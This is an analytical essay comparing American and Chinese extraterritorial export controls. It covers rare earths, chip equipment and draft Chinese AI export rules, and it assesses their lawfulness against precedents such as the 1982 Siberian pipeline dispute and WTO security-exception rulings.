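Dutch ministers have so far responded to the threat by lobbying. By June, cabinet members had been to Washington twice in a short period to discuss the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In December, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, made a last-minute effort to prevent the restrictions, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026). Lobbying makes sense while the bill can still fail or change, but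 if it passes, the government will have to decide within months whether formal control over ASML's exports is worth adopting a policy it opposes.

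## China's version of the American rules

China, the main target of the American rules, also claimed power over goods made abroad, which the Netherlands and Japan had not done when they controlled chipmaking machines. On October 9, 2025, its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) published Announcement No. 61, which required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before shipping certain rare earth products between foreign countries. These included some foreign-made products with only traces of Chinese material. MOFCOM suspended the announcement within a month, before its most far-reaching clauses took effect, but it still forbids foreign companies to transfer Chinese-origin dual-use goods to buyers on its blacklist.

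### From nuclear exports to a general law

China wrote its first modern export control rules in the 1990s, after joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they mainly concerned weapons of mass destruction. In 2020 it combined its separate rules in one statute, whose opening article put national security ahead of non-proliferation. *China's New Export Control Regulations*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), dates the change of purpose to that year.

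Much of the *Export Control Law of China* (2020), passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, would be familiar to an American exporter. It provides for licences, a list of controlled items, and a blacklist of foreign importers and end users. Article 12 also requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or should know, that they may endanger China's "national security or interest". This is broader than an American end-use control, which names particular uses, and an exporter can't easily tell what might endanger a national interest.

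The law also treats a Chinese citizen or company's provision of a controlled item to a foreigner as an export. The law firm Pillsbury, in *China's Export Control Law Formally Enacted* (2020), compares this to the American rule on showing controlled technology to foreign nationals and adds that the Chinese provision may cover transfers entirely outside China.

The law left its reach over foreign companies vague. Article 45 of the *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020, English text from China Daily) applies the law to the "re-export" of controlled items but does not define the term. Article 44 makes people and organisations outside China liable if they break the law and thereby endanger China's security or interests, but it sets no penalty. A German dealer holding a Chinese component could not have told from these articles whether it needed a licence to sell the component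 to Canada.

China fines exporters five to ten times the revenue from unlicensed exports worth 500,000 yuan or more, and ten to twenty times the revenue from sales to a blacklisted buyer. The maximum American civil penalty for a large sale is twice the sale's value.

### The Unreliable Entity List

MOFCOM announced a second kind of blacklist, the Unreliable Entity List, on May 31, 2019, about two weeks after Washington put Huawei on the U.S. Entity List. It issued the rules for the new list in September 2020, as the Chinese lawyer Tang (2020) recounts in *Navigating Chinese Unreliable Entity List*.

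The American Entity List restricts what a listed company can buy. China's closest equivalent is the blacklist in its Export Control Law, usually translated as the "control list" or "restricted namelist". China's Unreliable Entity List has a similar name, but it can shut a foreign company out of China altogether. Under MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020), the government can ban the company from trading with or investing in China, refuse entry to its staff, and fine it.

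One ground for listing a company is that it violated "normal market transaction principles" by stopping normal dealings with a Chinese business or discriminating against it, and caused serious damage. A supplier that dropped Huawei to comply with American rules could meet this description.

The Chinese government can give a company time to change its behaviour before the measures begin, and must remove it from the list if it does so and undoes the consequences. Removal from the American list requires a unanimous vote of the committee. The Chinese procedure is therefore better suited to bargaining, because the company knows it can end the measures by resuming business.

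Until 2025 the list consisted mostly of defence companies, according to Geopolitechs's *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths*. China added 14 organisations on the day it published Announcement No. 61. One was TechInsights, the laboratory that had helped to expose a gap in American enforcement by finding a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor. The listing bars Chinese people and companies from giving data to TechInsights, which could make other gaps harder to find.

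### Article 49

China first set out a clear claim over foreign-made goods in the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), which took effect on December 1, 2024. Article 49 allows MOFCOM to apply the regulation when someone outside China transfers any of these to particular countries, organisations or people:

- foreign-made dual-use items that contain specific Chinese dual-use items
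- dual-use items that someone made abroad with specific Chinese technologies or other Chinese dual-use items
- specific dual-use items of Chinese origin

The law firm Covington, in *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024), calls this framework "not dissimilar" from the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules. But the regulation's article does not create a licence requirement by itself. Under it, MOFCOM "may require" foreign companies to comply, so the ministry has to announce which goods and destinations are covered. Geopolitechs points out that the Chinese text also uses a loose legal term, roughly "with reference to", for how the regulation should apply to these companies, which in its view leaves the controls somewhere between law and policy.

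Article 49 sets no minimum for Chinese content, so MOFCOM could in principle use it to control a car battery made in Mexico with Chinese graphite (Geopolitechs' example) or a foreign chip containing Chinese gallium.

The 2024 regulation also has a watch list for foreign buyers who do not cooperate when MOFCOM tries to verify how they use Chinese goods. Exporters can still apply to supply them but must submit a risk assessment, and MOFCOM does not have to decide on these applications within the usual 45 working days. The American counterpart is the Unverified List, which covers buyers whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm.

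Another provision, Article 38, directly affects American enforcement by barring Chinese companies from accepting a foreign government's export control inspection without MOFCOM's consent. A company that accepts one anyway risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or 3 million in a serious case. BIS can put a company on the Entity List when the company's government keeps delaying an inspection, so a Chinese buyer of American equipment could lose its supplies because of a decision by MOFCOM.

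### What Announcement No. 61 covers

The announcement's effect depends on a two-part list in its appendix. The first part lists 13 rare earth materials: seven metals, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and some of their alloys and oxides. The second part lists magnets, along with parts, components and modules that contain them. It also lists sputtering targets, which are pieces of material from which a deposition machine knocks off atoms to coat a wafer.

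These materials matter to chipmakers. According to Geopolitechs, dysprosium helps magnets in lithography machines and ion implanters stay strong at high temperatures. Geopolitechs also mentions the yttrium oxide that lines the chambers of etching machines, but the list includes yttrium only as a metal and in sputtering targets.

MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025), the Chinese text, requires a licence for exports to any country other than China in three situations.

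Under China's de minimis rule, a foreign-made magnet, target or component on the second part of the list needs a licence if Chinese materials listed in the first part make up 0.1 percent or more of its value.

**Chinese technology.** An item on either part of the list needs a licence if its maker used Chinese technology for mining, smelting, separating or recycling rare earths or for making magnets. Suppose a South Korean factory makes dysprosium magnets from Australian ore using a process licensed from a Chinese company. The magnets contain nothing from China, but the factory would need MOFCOM's permission to sell them to Germany. The English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), seems to require the rare earths to be Chinese too, but the Chinese text has no such condition.

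Anyone who sends a listed item of Chinese origin from one foreign country to another needs a licence, much as American goods remain subject to the EAR abroad.

The technology clause is narrower than the American direct product rule because it has no test for equipment. If the South Korean factory used a Japanese process in Chinese-made furnaces, the clause would not cover its magnets. The American rule covers almost every modern chip because it includes an equipment test. MOFCOM could add one, since Article 49 refers to technologies "or other dual-use items".

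### The ten-dollar threshold

Suppose a Japanese company makes a motor module that moves wafers inside a chipmaking machine. The module sells for $10,000 and its magnets contain Chinese dysprosium. The Chinese threshold is:

0.1% × $10,000 = $10

Under the ordinary American threshold, controlled content would have to exceed:

25% × $10,000 = $2,500

The Chinese rule therefore applies at one 250th of the value. Only listed materials count, which excludes the neodymium and iron that make up most of the magnet, but a small amount of dysprosium is enough. Forty grams at $240 a kilogram would be worth $9.60, just under the threshold. If the price rose to $300, they would be worth $12 and the module would need a licence. Chinese export controls on a material tend to raise its price outside China, so they could bring more products under this rule.

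MOFCOM's documents are inconsistent about content worth exactly 0.1 percent of a product's value. The announcement covers content of 0.1 percent "and above", while the model notice in its appendix refers to content "higher than" 0.1 percent.

The more important question is whether the rule covers a $50 million machine that contains the motor. If the 0.1 percent test applies to the whole machine, the threshold is $50,000 of listed Chinese material, far more than a single motor would contain. The appendix covers "parts, components and modules", and a finished machine is not obviously any of these. But the model notice extends the rule to other products and applies the test to "each independently usable item". That could mean the machine, which a factory uses as a unit, or the motor inside it, which a technician can replace. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, was preparing for disruption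 and lobbying Dutch and American officials, according to a source familiar with the company cited by Geopolitechs.

China's 0.1 percent threshold looks extreme next to the American threshold for ordinary goods, but less so next to the one for some advanced chipmaking tools, which is zero.

### Who could expect a refusal

Under Announcement No. 61, MOFCOM would "in principle" refuse licences for foreign military users and for uses involving weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or an increase in military potential. It would also refuse them for buyers on its control list or watch list, and for subsidiaries in which those buyers hold 50 percent or more.

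The ownership clause resembles the Affiliates Rule, which BIS had issued ten days earlier. In *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items*, the law firm Jones Day reads it as a direct response. But the Affiliates Rule creates a licence requirement, while the Chinese clause changes only how MOFCOM treats an application the seller already has to make. The American rule also adds up the stakes of several owners, which the Chinese clause does not mention.

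The clause's scope is unclear. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* concludes that it appears to apply only to items covered by the same announcement, not to the rest of China's control list.

China would individually review exports if the buyer would use the item to develop or make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory chips with 256 or more layers, or to make the equipment and materials for producing them. It would do the same for exports used in research on AI with potential military uses. The categories closely follow the American ones, although the American limit for flash memory is stricter, at 128 layers.

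For foreign chipmakers, this review would be milder than the US presumption of denial that Chinese factories often face. But it would apply in every country, regardless of its relations with China. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all make chips within these limits. MOFCOM could approve supplies for one of them and delay those for another, and the announcement gives no criteria for the decision.

The only exemption is for medical emergencies, epidemics and disaster relief, when the exporter needs no licence but has to inform MOFCOM within ten working days.

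### The two systems compared

| Subject | American rules | Chinese rules of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content of foreign-made goods | Controlled American content above 25% for most destinations, 10% for embargoed countries, and 0% for certain goods | Listed Chinese rare earths worth 0.1% or more of a listed item |
| Technology used abroad | Direct products of specified technology or software | Listed items made with Chinese rare earth technology |
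| Equipment used abroad | Products of a plant or major component derived from American technology or software | No test |
| Domestic goods abroad | All remain subject to the EAR, but many need no licence | Listed rare earth items need a licence for any country except China |
| Transfers within a foreign country | May need a licence | Seller must notify the recipient, but needs no licence |
| Ownership | Licence requirement extends to companies owned 50% or more by listed ones, with stakes added together | Expected refusal extends to subsidiaries held 50% or more by a listed buyer |
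| Military users | Licence requirements for certain countries, including China | Refusal in principle, whatever the country |
| Advanced chips | Often a presumption of denial for China | Individual review, whatever the country |
| Help from the country's own people | Americans need a licence to support advanced chip factories in China | Chinese people need a licence to support foreign rare earth production |
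| Friendly countries | 33 exempt from the main equipment rules | No exemptions |

The rule on help from Chinese people comes from a companion measure, Announcement No. 62, which also controls rare earth technologies. Geopolitechs compares the rule to the American limits on US persons. Under it, a Chinese engineer would need permission to help a magnet factory in Vietnam, even if the work involved no controlled item.

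### Materials instead of technology

The American rules work because chipmakers cannot easily do without American tools and software. China's leverage comes from materials. It refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and makes most rare-earth magnets.

Geopolitechs argues that this kind of advantage is easier to lose. Other countries can open mines and refineries, and the fear of Chinese controls gives them a reason to do so. The Australian company Lynas, for example, began producing separated dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025. But a new refinery takes years to build, and many of the people who know how to run one are Chinese. The technology clause and Announcement No. 62 target this reliance on Chinese know-how, since they would let MOFCOM restrict the sales and staff of new competitors that depend on it. They would do little against a company like Lynas if its process doesn't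 use Chinese know-how.

A foreign company would also have found the Chinese rules harder to interpret. BIS has published detailed guidance on its rules, whereas Announcement No. 61 and its appendices take up about five pages. They do not specify which price a company should use to value its dysprosium, or whether a process that a Chinese engineer taught abroad 15 years ago still counts as Chinese technology. Even specialists disagreed about what the technology clause covers. White & Case says it covers the rare earth metals, while Jones Day says it covers magnets and targets. The clause covers both, because the Chinese text refers to the whole appendix.

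A company that was unsure could email MOFCOM. It could apply online, but the Chinese version of its documents would be authoritative. MOFCOM may have intended to publish more guidance before the main clauses took effect on December 1, 2025.

Vague rules have some advantages for the government that writes them. MOFCOM could ignore most trade and use the announcement against a few buyers, and cautious companies might avoid doubtful sales without being told to. American officials have similar discretion over licences, and BIS can be just as selective in sending letters that tell a company it needs one. But an American exporter can usually find out from published rules whether it needs to apply.

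### How China would have enforced it

MOFCOM planned to track Chinese rare earths through a chain of notices. For example, a Chinese exporter of dysprosium would tell its Japanese customer that the metal was subject to the rule. The customer would state the percentage of Chinese rare earths in its magnets when it sold them to a motor company, which would do the same for its buyers. The chain would break if one company lied or lost track, and testing a magnet does not readily show where its dysprosium was mined.

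Like the United States, China cannot search factories in other countries, but it can use its watch list or control list to cut off supplies to a company that breaks its rules or refuses to answer questions. This threat is serious for a magnet maker with no other source of dysprosium, but much less so for an American defence contractor that MOFCOM already refuses to supply.

Nobody knows how well this would have worked, because the clauses on content and technology never took effect and the clause on Chinese-origin items applied for only about four weeks.

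MOFCOM may have used the same power earlier, in private. Jones Day and White & Case treat Announcement No. 61 as China's first use of extraterritorial export controls. But Geopolitechs cites South Korean press reports that China wrote to South Korean manufacturers after it restricted rare earths in April 2025. The letters reportedly told makers of batteries, displays and other products not to sell equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military or its contractors. If the reports are accurate, China had already tried to control foreign-made goods before the announcement, which was its first published rule of this kind.

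MOFCOM justified the announcement by saying that foreign organisations had passed on Chinese rare earths, sometimes after processing them, for military use. It also called controls on such items common international practice, in remarks that the metals information service SMM published as *Ministry of Commerce: The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls Is Limited*. In a 2026 study funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues conclude instead that China built its system mainly for deterrence and coercion in economic conflicts, with industrial policy as a secondary aim. The announcement's terms are consistent with both accounts. Preventing military use explains the refusals for armed forces, but not why civilian chip factories would need individual approval.

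### The exchange of suspensions

After Trump and Xi reached their truce at Busan, both governments suspended their newest rules. China did so on November 7, 2025, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement of the Ministry of Commerce 2025 No. 61* (2025). The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule three days later. Both suspensions were to last a year.

China paused Announcement No. 61 and its other October measures, which covered rare earth technologies and equipment, industrial diamonds, lithium batteries and five more rare earths, including holmium and erbium.

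Neither side let its rules return after the year-long pause. On November 9, 2026, MOFCOM extended the Chinese pause by two months to January 10, 2027, in a statement that gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American suspension now ends on the same date. The *China* entry in the policy database Global Trade Alert lists January 11, 2027 as the day Announcement No. 61 takes effect.

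The matching dates give each government a way to respond if the other lets its rule return. They also leave companies little time to prepare. A magnet maker that has to trace its materials through several suppliers cannot finish in the days between a failed negotiation and January 11, so it has to start before it knows whether the rule will apply.

Washington kept its existing foreign direct product rules for chips, and Beijing kept its earlier licence requirement for seven medium and heavy rare earths, introduced in MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025). A Chinese company still needs permission to export dysprosium to Japan, for example, and under the 2024 regulation the Japanese buyer has to promise not to pass the material to anyone else without MOFCOM's consent. China can therefore influence what happens to its rare earths abroad without Announcement No. 61, at least until the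 buyer turns them into something else.

China has separately paused a rule that applies only to the United States. In December 2024 it decided in principle to refuse exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to American buyers, and to examine graphite sales more strictly. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that this clause remains suspended until January 27, 2027. The suspension does not cover the same announcement's ban on dual-use exports to American military users. American chip companies can therefore apply to buy Chinese gallium, but they still need a licence.

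### New listings during the truce

China has continued to control sales between foreign companies by naming the buyers. On February 24, 2026, MOFCOM (2026) put 20 Japanese organisations on its control list, including a shipbuilding company in the Mitsubishi Heavy Industries group. It barred Chinese exporters from selling them dual-use items and barred "overseas organizations and individuals" from providing them with dual-use items of Chinese origin. It put another 20, including the carmaker Subaru, on its watch list. White & Case had found no published watch list four months earlier.

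In April 2026, MOFCOM extended the ban on overseas transfers to seven EU organisations, including the Belgian arms maker FN Herstal (MOFCOM, 2026). In July it applied the ban to 14 more, the day after the EU sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia. MOFCOM described the July listings as a response to the EU's action (MOFCOM, 2026).

These bans are broader than Announcement No. 61 because they cover every kind of Chinese dual-use item, not only rare earths. They are much narrower in how they treat foreign products that contain Chinese items. For example, a German distributor is barred from selling Chinese dysprosium magnets to the Mitsubishi shipbuilder. But if a German company builds the same magnets into a motor, the motor is probably a German product, and the wording of the ban does not clearly cover it. Only the suspended content clause would cover the motor.

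The truce did not stop new measures against the United States either. In June 2026, MOFCOM (2026) added ten American organisations to the control list after Washington put more Chinese firms on its list of "Chinese military companies". On August 5, China tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States. The Japanese trade-security organisation CISTEC, in *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), connects the drone controls to American restrictions on foreign-made communications equipment and on imports linked to forced labour. Both governments evidently treated the truce as pausing particular rules but still allowing new ones.

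### AI models deployed abroad

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on AI technologies, an area in which it competes directly with the United States. Two ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that China prohibits or restricts for export. The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law rather than the Export Control Law. The draft adds 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies, of which 23 concern AI, according to Global Times's *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

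China has used the catalogue for AI before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, MOFCOM added technology for personalised recommendations, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. The new draft is much broader. Among other things, it would prohibit the export of core technologies from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. It also lists design technologies for AI chips with stacked components.

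The draft covers the deployment of models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access over the internet. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it excludes websites, apps, software services and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other programs can use a model. The effect depends on how a customer obtains the model. Suppose a bank in Singapore wants to use a Chinese one:

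| What happens | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The bank sends questions to the model through an API | Not covered |
| The bank downloads a model that the developer has already published | Not covered |
| The developer installs an unpublished model on the bank's servers | Covered, if the model contains restricted technology |
| The developer runs the model in its own data centre in Singapore | Simplified licensing |

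MOFCOM also promised simplified licensing for open-source exports. Chinese developers have won foreign users largely by publishing their models and charging low prices, so a strict rule would have hurt their business. The ministry said that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, such as AI systems that write malicious software by themselves. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the revision is routine and not directed at any country. However, AsiaOne notes that earlier in the year officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

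The draft differs from both recent American approaches to AI. The November 2026 BIS rule restricts chips according to who uses them over the internet, while the Chinese draft does not regulate access over the internet. The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended American control to some models that foreign companies trained on American-designed chips. The Chinese draft, as AsiaOne and Global Times describe it, concerns Chinese technology that leaves China. Neither outlet reports a claim over models that foreign companies build for themselves with Chinese technology, so the draft appears to have no equivalent of the technology clause in Announcement No. 61.

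Public consultation on the draft closed on November 15, 2026. Until the final rules appear, companies have to register certain technology transfers. By October 22, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so registration mainly gives the government a record of which technology is leaving the country.

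## Whether extraterritorial controls are lawful

The United States and China have both claimed the right to license sales between companies outside both countries. No treaty specifies when a government may do this, so its lawfulness depends mainly on customary international law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. National security is the best legal justification for either country's rules. It is a strong justification for controlling an AI processor going to a military laboratory, but a weak one for many of the ordinary goods the rules also cover.

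### Grounds for regulating conduct abroad

A state needs a recognised connection with conduct abroad before it can make laws about it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers, lists the accepted connections in its 2018 restatement of US foreign relations law. Four of them matter here:

- Territory: a state can regulate people, property and conduct within its borders.
- Nationality: it can regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere.
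- Effects: it can regulate conduct abroad that has a direct, substantial and foreseeable effect at home, such as a foreign price-fixing cartel.
- Protection: it can regulate foreigners' conduct abroad that is directed against its security or a few other fundamental interests. Espionage and counterfeiting its currency are the usual examples.

The two countries' rules do about equally well on this test:

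| Ground | American foreign direct product rule | China's Announcement No. 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Does not fit a sale from Taiwan to China | Does not fit a sale from South Korea to Germany |
| Nationality | Does not fit a Taiwanese seller | Does not fit a South Korean seller |
| Effects | Weak, because any harm depends on what the Chinese buyer later does | Weak, because any harm depends on what the foreign buyer later does |
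| Protection | Good for chips with serious military uses, weak for ordinary goods | Good for magnets in weapons, weak for supplies to civilian chip factories |

Jurisdiction based on nationality supports the American and Chinese rules on what each country's own engineers may do abroad. Territorial jurisdiction lets either government set conditions when a machine or a shipment of dysprosium leaves the country. For later sales between foreigners, both governments rely mostly on the protective principle.

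MOFCOM issued Announcement No. 61 to safeguard "national security and national interests". "National interests" could cover almost any policy, as could the "foreign policy" purposes in American export control law. The protective principle of jurisdiction is much narrower than either.

China's defenders also appeal to reciprocity. Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* reports that Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, considers China's rule a moderate response to the Affiliates Rule. That may be a fair political point, but it does not justify the rule legally, because international law lets a state take countermeasures only against the state that wronged it, and Announcement No. 61 covered sellers in every foreign country.

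### The Siberian pipeline

Governments argued over these grounds most fully in 1982. In December 1981, Poland's government had declared martial law and imprisoned officials of the trade union Solidarity. President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and stopped American exports of equipment for a 3,500-mile pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The turbines that European companies were building for the pipeline's compressor stations needed rotors from the American company General Electric.

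European governments neither followed Reagan's example nor called the ban illegal. In a 1993 report for the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, Lowenfeld describes their differences with Washington at this stage as political rather than legal.

The ban had a gap, as Perlow (1983), in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*, explains. British and Italian manufacturers already had some of the rotors, and the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence from General Electric to make more. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to three kinds of sale to the Soviet Union:

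- oil and gas equipment from foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, even if it contained no American parts or technology
- American equipment that was already abroad
- foreign products of American technology, if the maker paid royalties to an American company, had agreed to follow US export rules, or had received technology for which the United States required a written assurance

The third category was a direct product rule. Earlier rules of this kind had relied on written assurances, so buyers knew of the restrictions in advance. The new one also covered companies that had given no assurance, including contracts they had already signed. The Commerce Department estimated that the June measures affected about 13 foreign licensees and seven subsidiaries. AEG-Kanis, a West German turbine maker, stood to lose a contract worth 650 million marks, putting more than 1,000 jobs at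 risk.

This time the allies told their companies to deliver. Britain used a blocking law to order four companies to do so, and its trade minister, Peter Rees, told parliament that he had expressed "strong objection" in Washington (Hansard, 1982). France requisitioned the services of Dresser-France, a subsidiary of the Texan company Dresser, with criminal penalties if it refused. On August 26, French police supervised the loading of the company's compressors onto a ship bound for the Soviet Union. The same day, the US Commerce Department barred Dresser-France from all trade in American exports.

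The department issued similar orders against British, Italian, West German and other French companies. It soon limited the orders to oil and gas equipment, partly because officials feared a full ban would severely damage John Brown, a struggling British manufacturer.

### Europe's objections and the Sensor case

In August the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, argued in *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) that the June rules had no valid jurisdictional ground. They said the territorial ground did not apply because the conduct took place in Europe, and the protective ground did not apply because Reagan had used the foreign policy section of the export control statute, not the national security section. They also argued that the effects ground did not apply, since European sales to a Siberian pipeline did no direct harm inside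 the United States.

The Communities argued that a company has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office. They relied on the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction* judgment, which was not conclusive because it concerned which state could bring a claim on behalf of a company, not which state could regulate it. American lawyers were also becoming more willing to accept some regulation of foreign subsidiaries.

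The objection to controlling goods by their origin was stronger. The European Communities wrote that "goods and technology do not have any nationality" and that they knew of no rule that let a state claim power over people abroad because they held goods from that state. Perlow agreed that such controls had no accepted basis. This objection matters most for chips, because TSMC and Samsung are not subsidiaries of American companies.

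A Dutch court considered the June rules in a contract dispute. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground. The delivery terms listed the Soviet Union, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, a summary for law students. Sensor said the American rules prevented it from delivering, and the French company sued.

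On September 17, 1982, the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to perform the contract. According to the Institut de Droit International report, the court held that a company organised under Dutch law and doing business in the Netherlands was not American, whoever owned its shares. It also held that the exports could not have direct or illegal consequences for the United States, so American security interests did not justify the ban.

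*Sensor* is a useful precedent against claims based on ownership, but less so against the foreign direct product rule, because the case involved an American-owned company rather than an independent one that used American technology. Also, a single trial court decided the case, and it could order Sensor to deliver but could not stop the US government from punishing the company.

American officials and judges were more deferential. The Commerce Department official who heard Dresser's appeal against its trade ban said that a challenge under international law was outside his jurisdiction. In court, the government argued that an export of technology continues for as long as a foreign licensee may use it, so stopping the French compressors controlled an American export. Perlow objects that the department's own regulations treated the act of sending or releasing the information as the export. The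 judge had some doubt about the trade ban but refused to suspend it, because that would take away one of the president's means of influencing the Soviet Union.

Reagan withdrew the June rules on November 13, 1982, along with the original pipeline sanctions, and the department revoked its orders against the companies. He announced an agreement with the allies on economic policy towards the Soviet Union, but within hours France denied being a party to it. Lowenfeld judged that the dispute had done Washington more harm than good, because it turned attention from repression in Poland to a quarrel among allies.

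The United States did not concede that its controls were unlawful. The following year Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, called the problem a conflict of foreign policies that needed a diplomatic solution (Cogswell, 1984, *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*). The Europeans protested again that spring, when the administration proposed an export control bill that would keep its power to impose such rules.

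The 1982 dispute is still good evidence that many states did not accept this kind of jurisdiction, and customary law depends on what states accept. But it does not settle whether the chip controls are legal, because Washington now justifies them on national security grounds, which it did not do in 1982.

### Teter's case against the Entity List versions

Teter accepts that national security can justify a direct product rule for sensitive goods or for a short list of dangerous buyers. But Teter objects to the versions that apply because of who is buying, since they also cover products that BIS lets companies sell almost anywhere, such as games consoles and old laptops. Teter argues that BIS could put such a product on the control list if it endangered the United States.

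Teter's main example is Seagate. Its hard drives were ordinary goods that generally needed no licence, and most of the steps in making them were ordinary too. The drives came under the rule because Seagate had used machines derived from controlled American technology to coat parts of them. Teter considers this connection too indirect to show a threat to security.

This argument against the controls is strongest when the buyer is mainly commercial. If a buyer makes missiles, even an office computer may help it, so a ban on all sales is easier to justify. The Affiliates Rule would make a ban harder to justify. As Teter points out, it would cover a company that was half British-owned and half owned by 50 listed companies with 1 percent each, although none of the 50 could control it. The argument is weaker against the footnote 5 version, which covers only chipmaking equipment and parts.

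Teter also argues that BIS has exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the government control items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and Teter takes this to mean jurisdiction that already exists under international law. American courts have presumed since the *Charming Betsy* case of 1804 that Congress does not mean to violate international law unless it says so clearly. The act also states that unilateral controls "should be limited" to protecting specific American interests, and that officials should consider the effect on American competitiveness.

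These are real limits, but a court might not enforce them. The act mentions foreign policy interests as well as national security, and "should" is not a clear prohibition. The act also expressly covers reexports and transfers by foreign persons, and the original direct product rule was nearly 60 years old when Congress passed it. If Congress enacts the MATCH Act, its clear text would largely answer the statutory objection for the chipmaking tools it covers, but the objection under international law would remain.

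### The case for the American rules

Supporters can reply that companies choose to buy American technology and so accept the conditions attached to it. The European Communities rejected this argument in 1982, arguing that a private contract cannot give a government powers it lacks under international law.

Even if consent counts, how much it counts depends on what the buyer knew. A factory that signs a written assurance before it receives American technology has agreed to definite terms. A factory that bought an American machine in 2015 could not have known that BIS would restrict sales to Huawei in 2020. A toolmaker whose supplier's supplier used an American tester has agreed to nothing. Under China's controls, likewise, a Japanese company may promise MOFCOM not to resell dysprosium, but a motor maker that later buys the company's magnets has made no such promise.

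The protective principle offers a better defence. Voetelink concludes in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (2023) that security concerns can in principle justify the direct product rules, although the United States should explain its decisions better. Dodge, however, argues in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* that applying the rules to foreign companies abroad appears to violate customary international law.

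Whether the protective ground applies depends largely on what it means for conduct to be "directed against" a state's security. On a strict reading, the seller must intend to harm the state, so the ground would not cover a Taiwanese distributor that sells processors to a Chinese cloud company just to make money. But that reading would also excuse someone who sells parts for a nuclear weapon just to make money, and few governments would accept that defence. A broader reading, which does not require intent to harm, is more sensible when the goods have an important military use and the seller has reason to expect that use. The argument is therefore stronger for the versions of the rule that cover advanced chips and supercomputers than for a ban on selling hard drives to Huawei.

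### What counts as a security claim in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, bans most export restrictions other than duties. Article XXI exempts action that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must either concern nuclear materials or trade in arms and other goods that supply a military, or be taken during a war "or other emergency in international relations".

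The United States maintains that each government alone can judge whether it meets this exception. In 2019 a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) disagreed in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia. The panel required three things:

1. An emergency has to exist as a matter of fact, and the panel decides whether it does. Ordinary political or economic disagreements are not enough.
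2. The government can define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and cannot relabel a trade interest as a security one. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more it has to explain.
3. The measure must be a plausible way to protect those interests.

Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the restrictions were plausibly related to it. The test is therefore lenient, but a government can fail it. In December 2022 another panel found that American concerns about Hong Kong did not amount to an emergency, and a panel might find that competition in AI does not either.

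The United States would have a better argument under the clause on military supplies, at least for chips that could reach the Chinese armed forces. China could use the same clause to defend its refusal to supply foreign militaries with rare earths. Neither government could easily use it to defend restrictions on sales to purely civilian factories.

### Security rules as bargaining chips

A government that trades away a security rule weakens its claim that the rule was necessary. Teter argues that the United States did this when it suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for China suspending its rare earth controls, and sees the exchange as a sign of bad faith.

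Suspending the rule does not show that it had no security purpose. Missiles and fighter aircraft contain rare earth magnets, so securing a supply of them served American security as well as industry. Governments also give up weapons in arms control treaties without implying that the weapons were unimportant. But Washington suspended the rule for a year and then extended the suspension by two months, so it could evidently tolerate the sales it had said it needed to stop. China has the same difficulty, because it paused a rule it had justified as a way to keep its materials out of foreign weapons.

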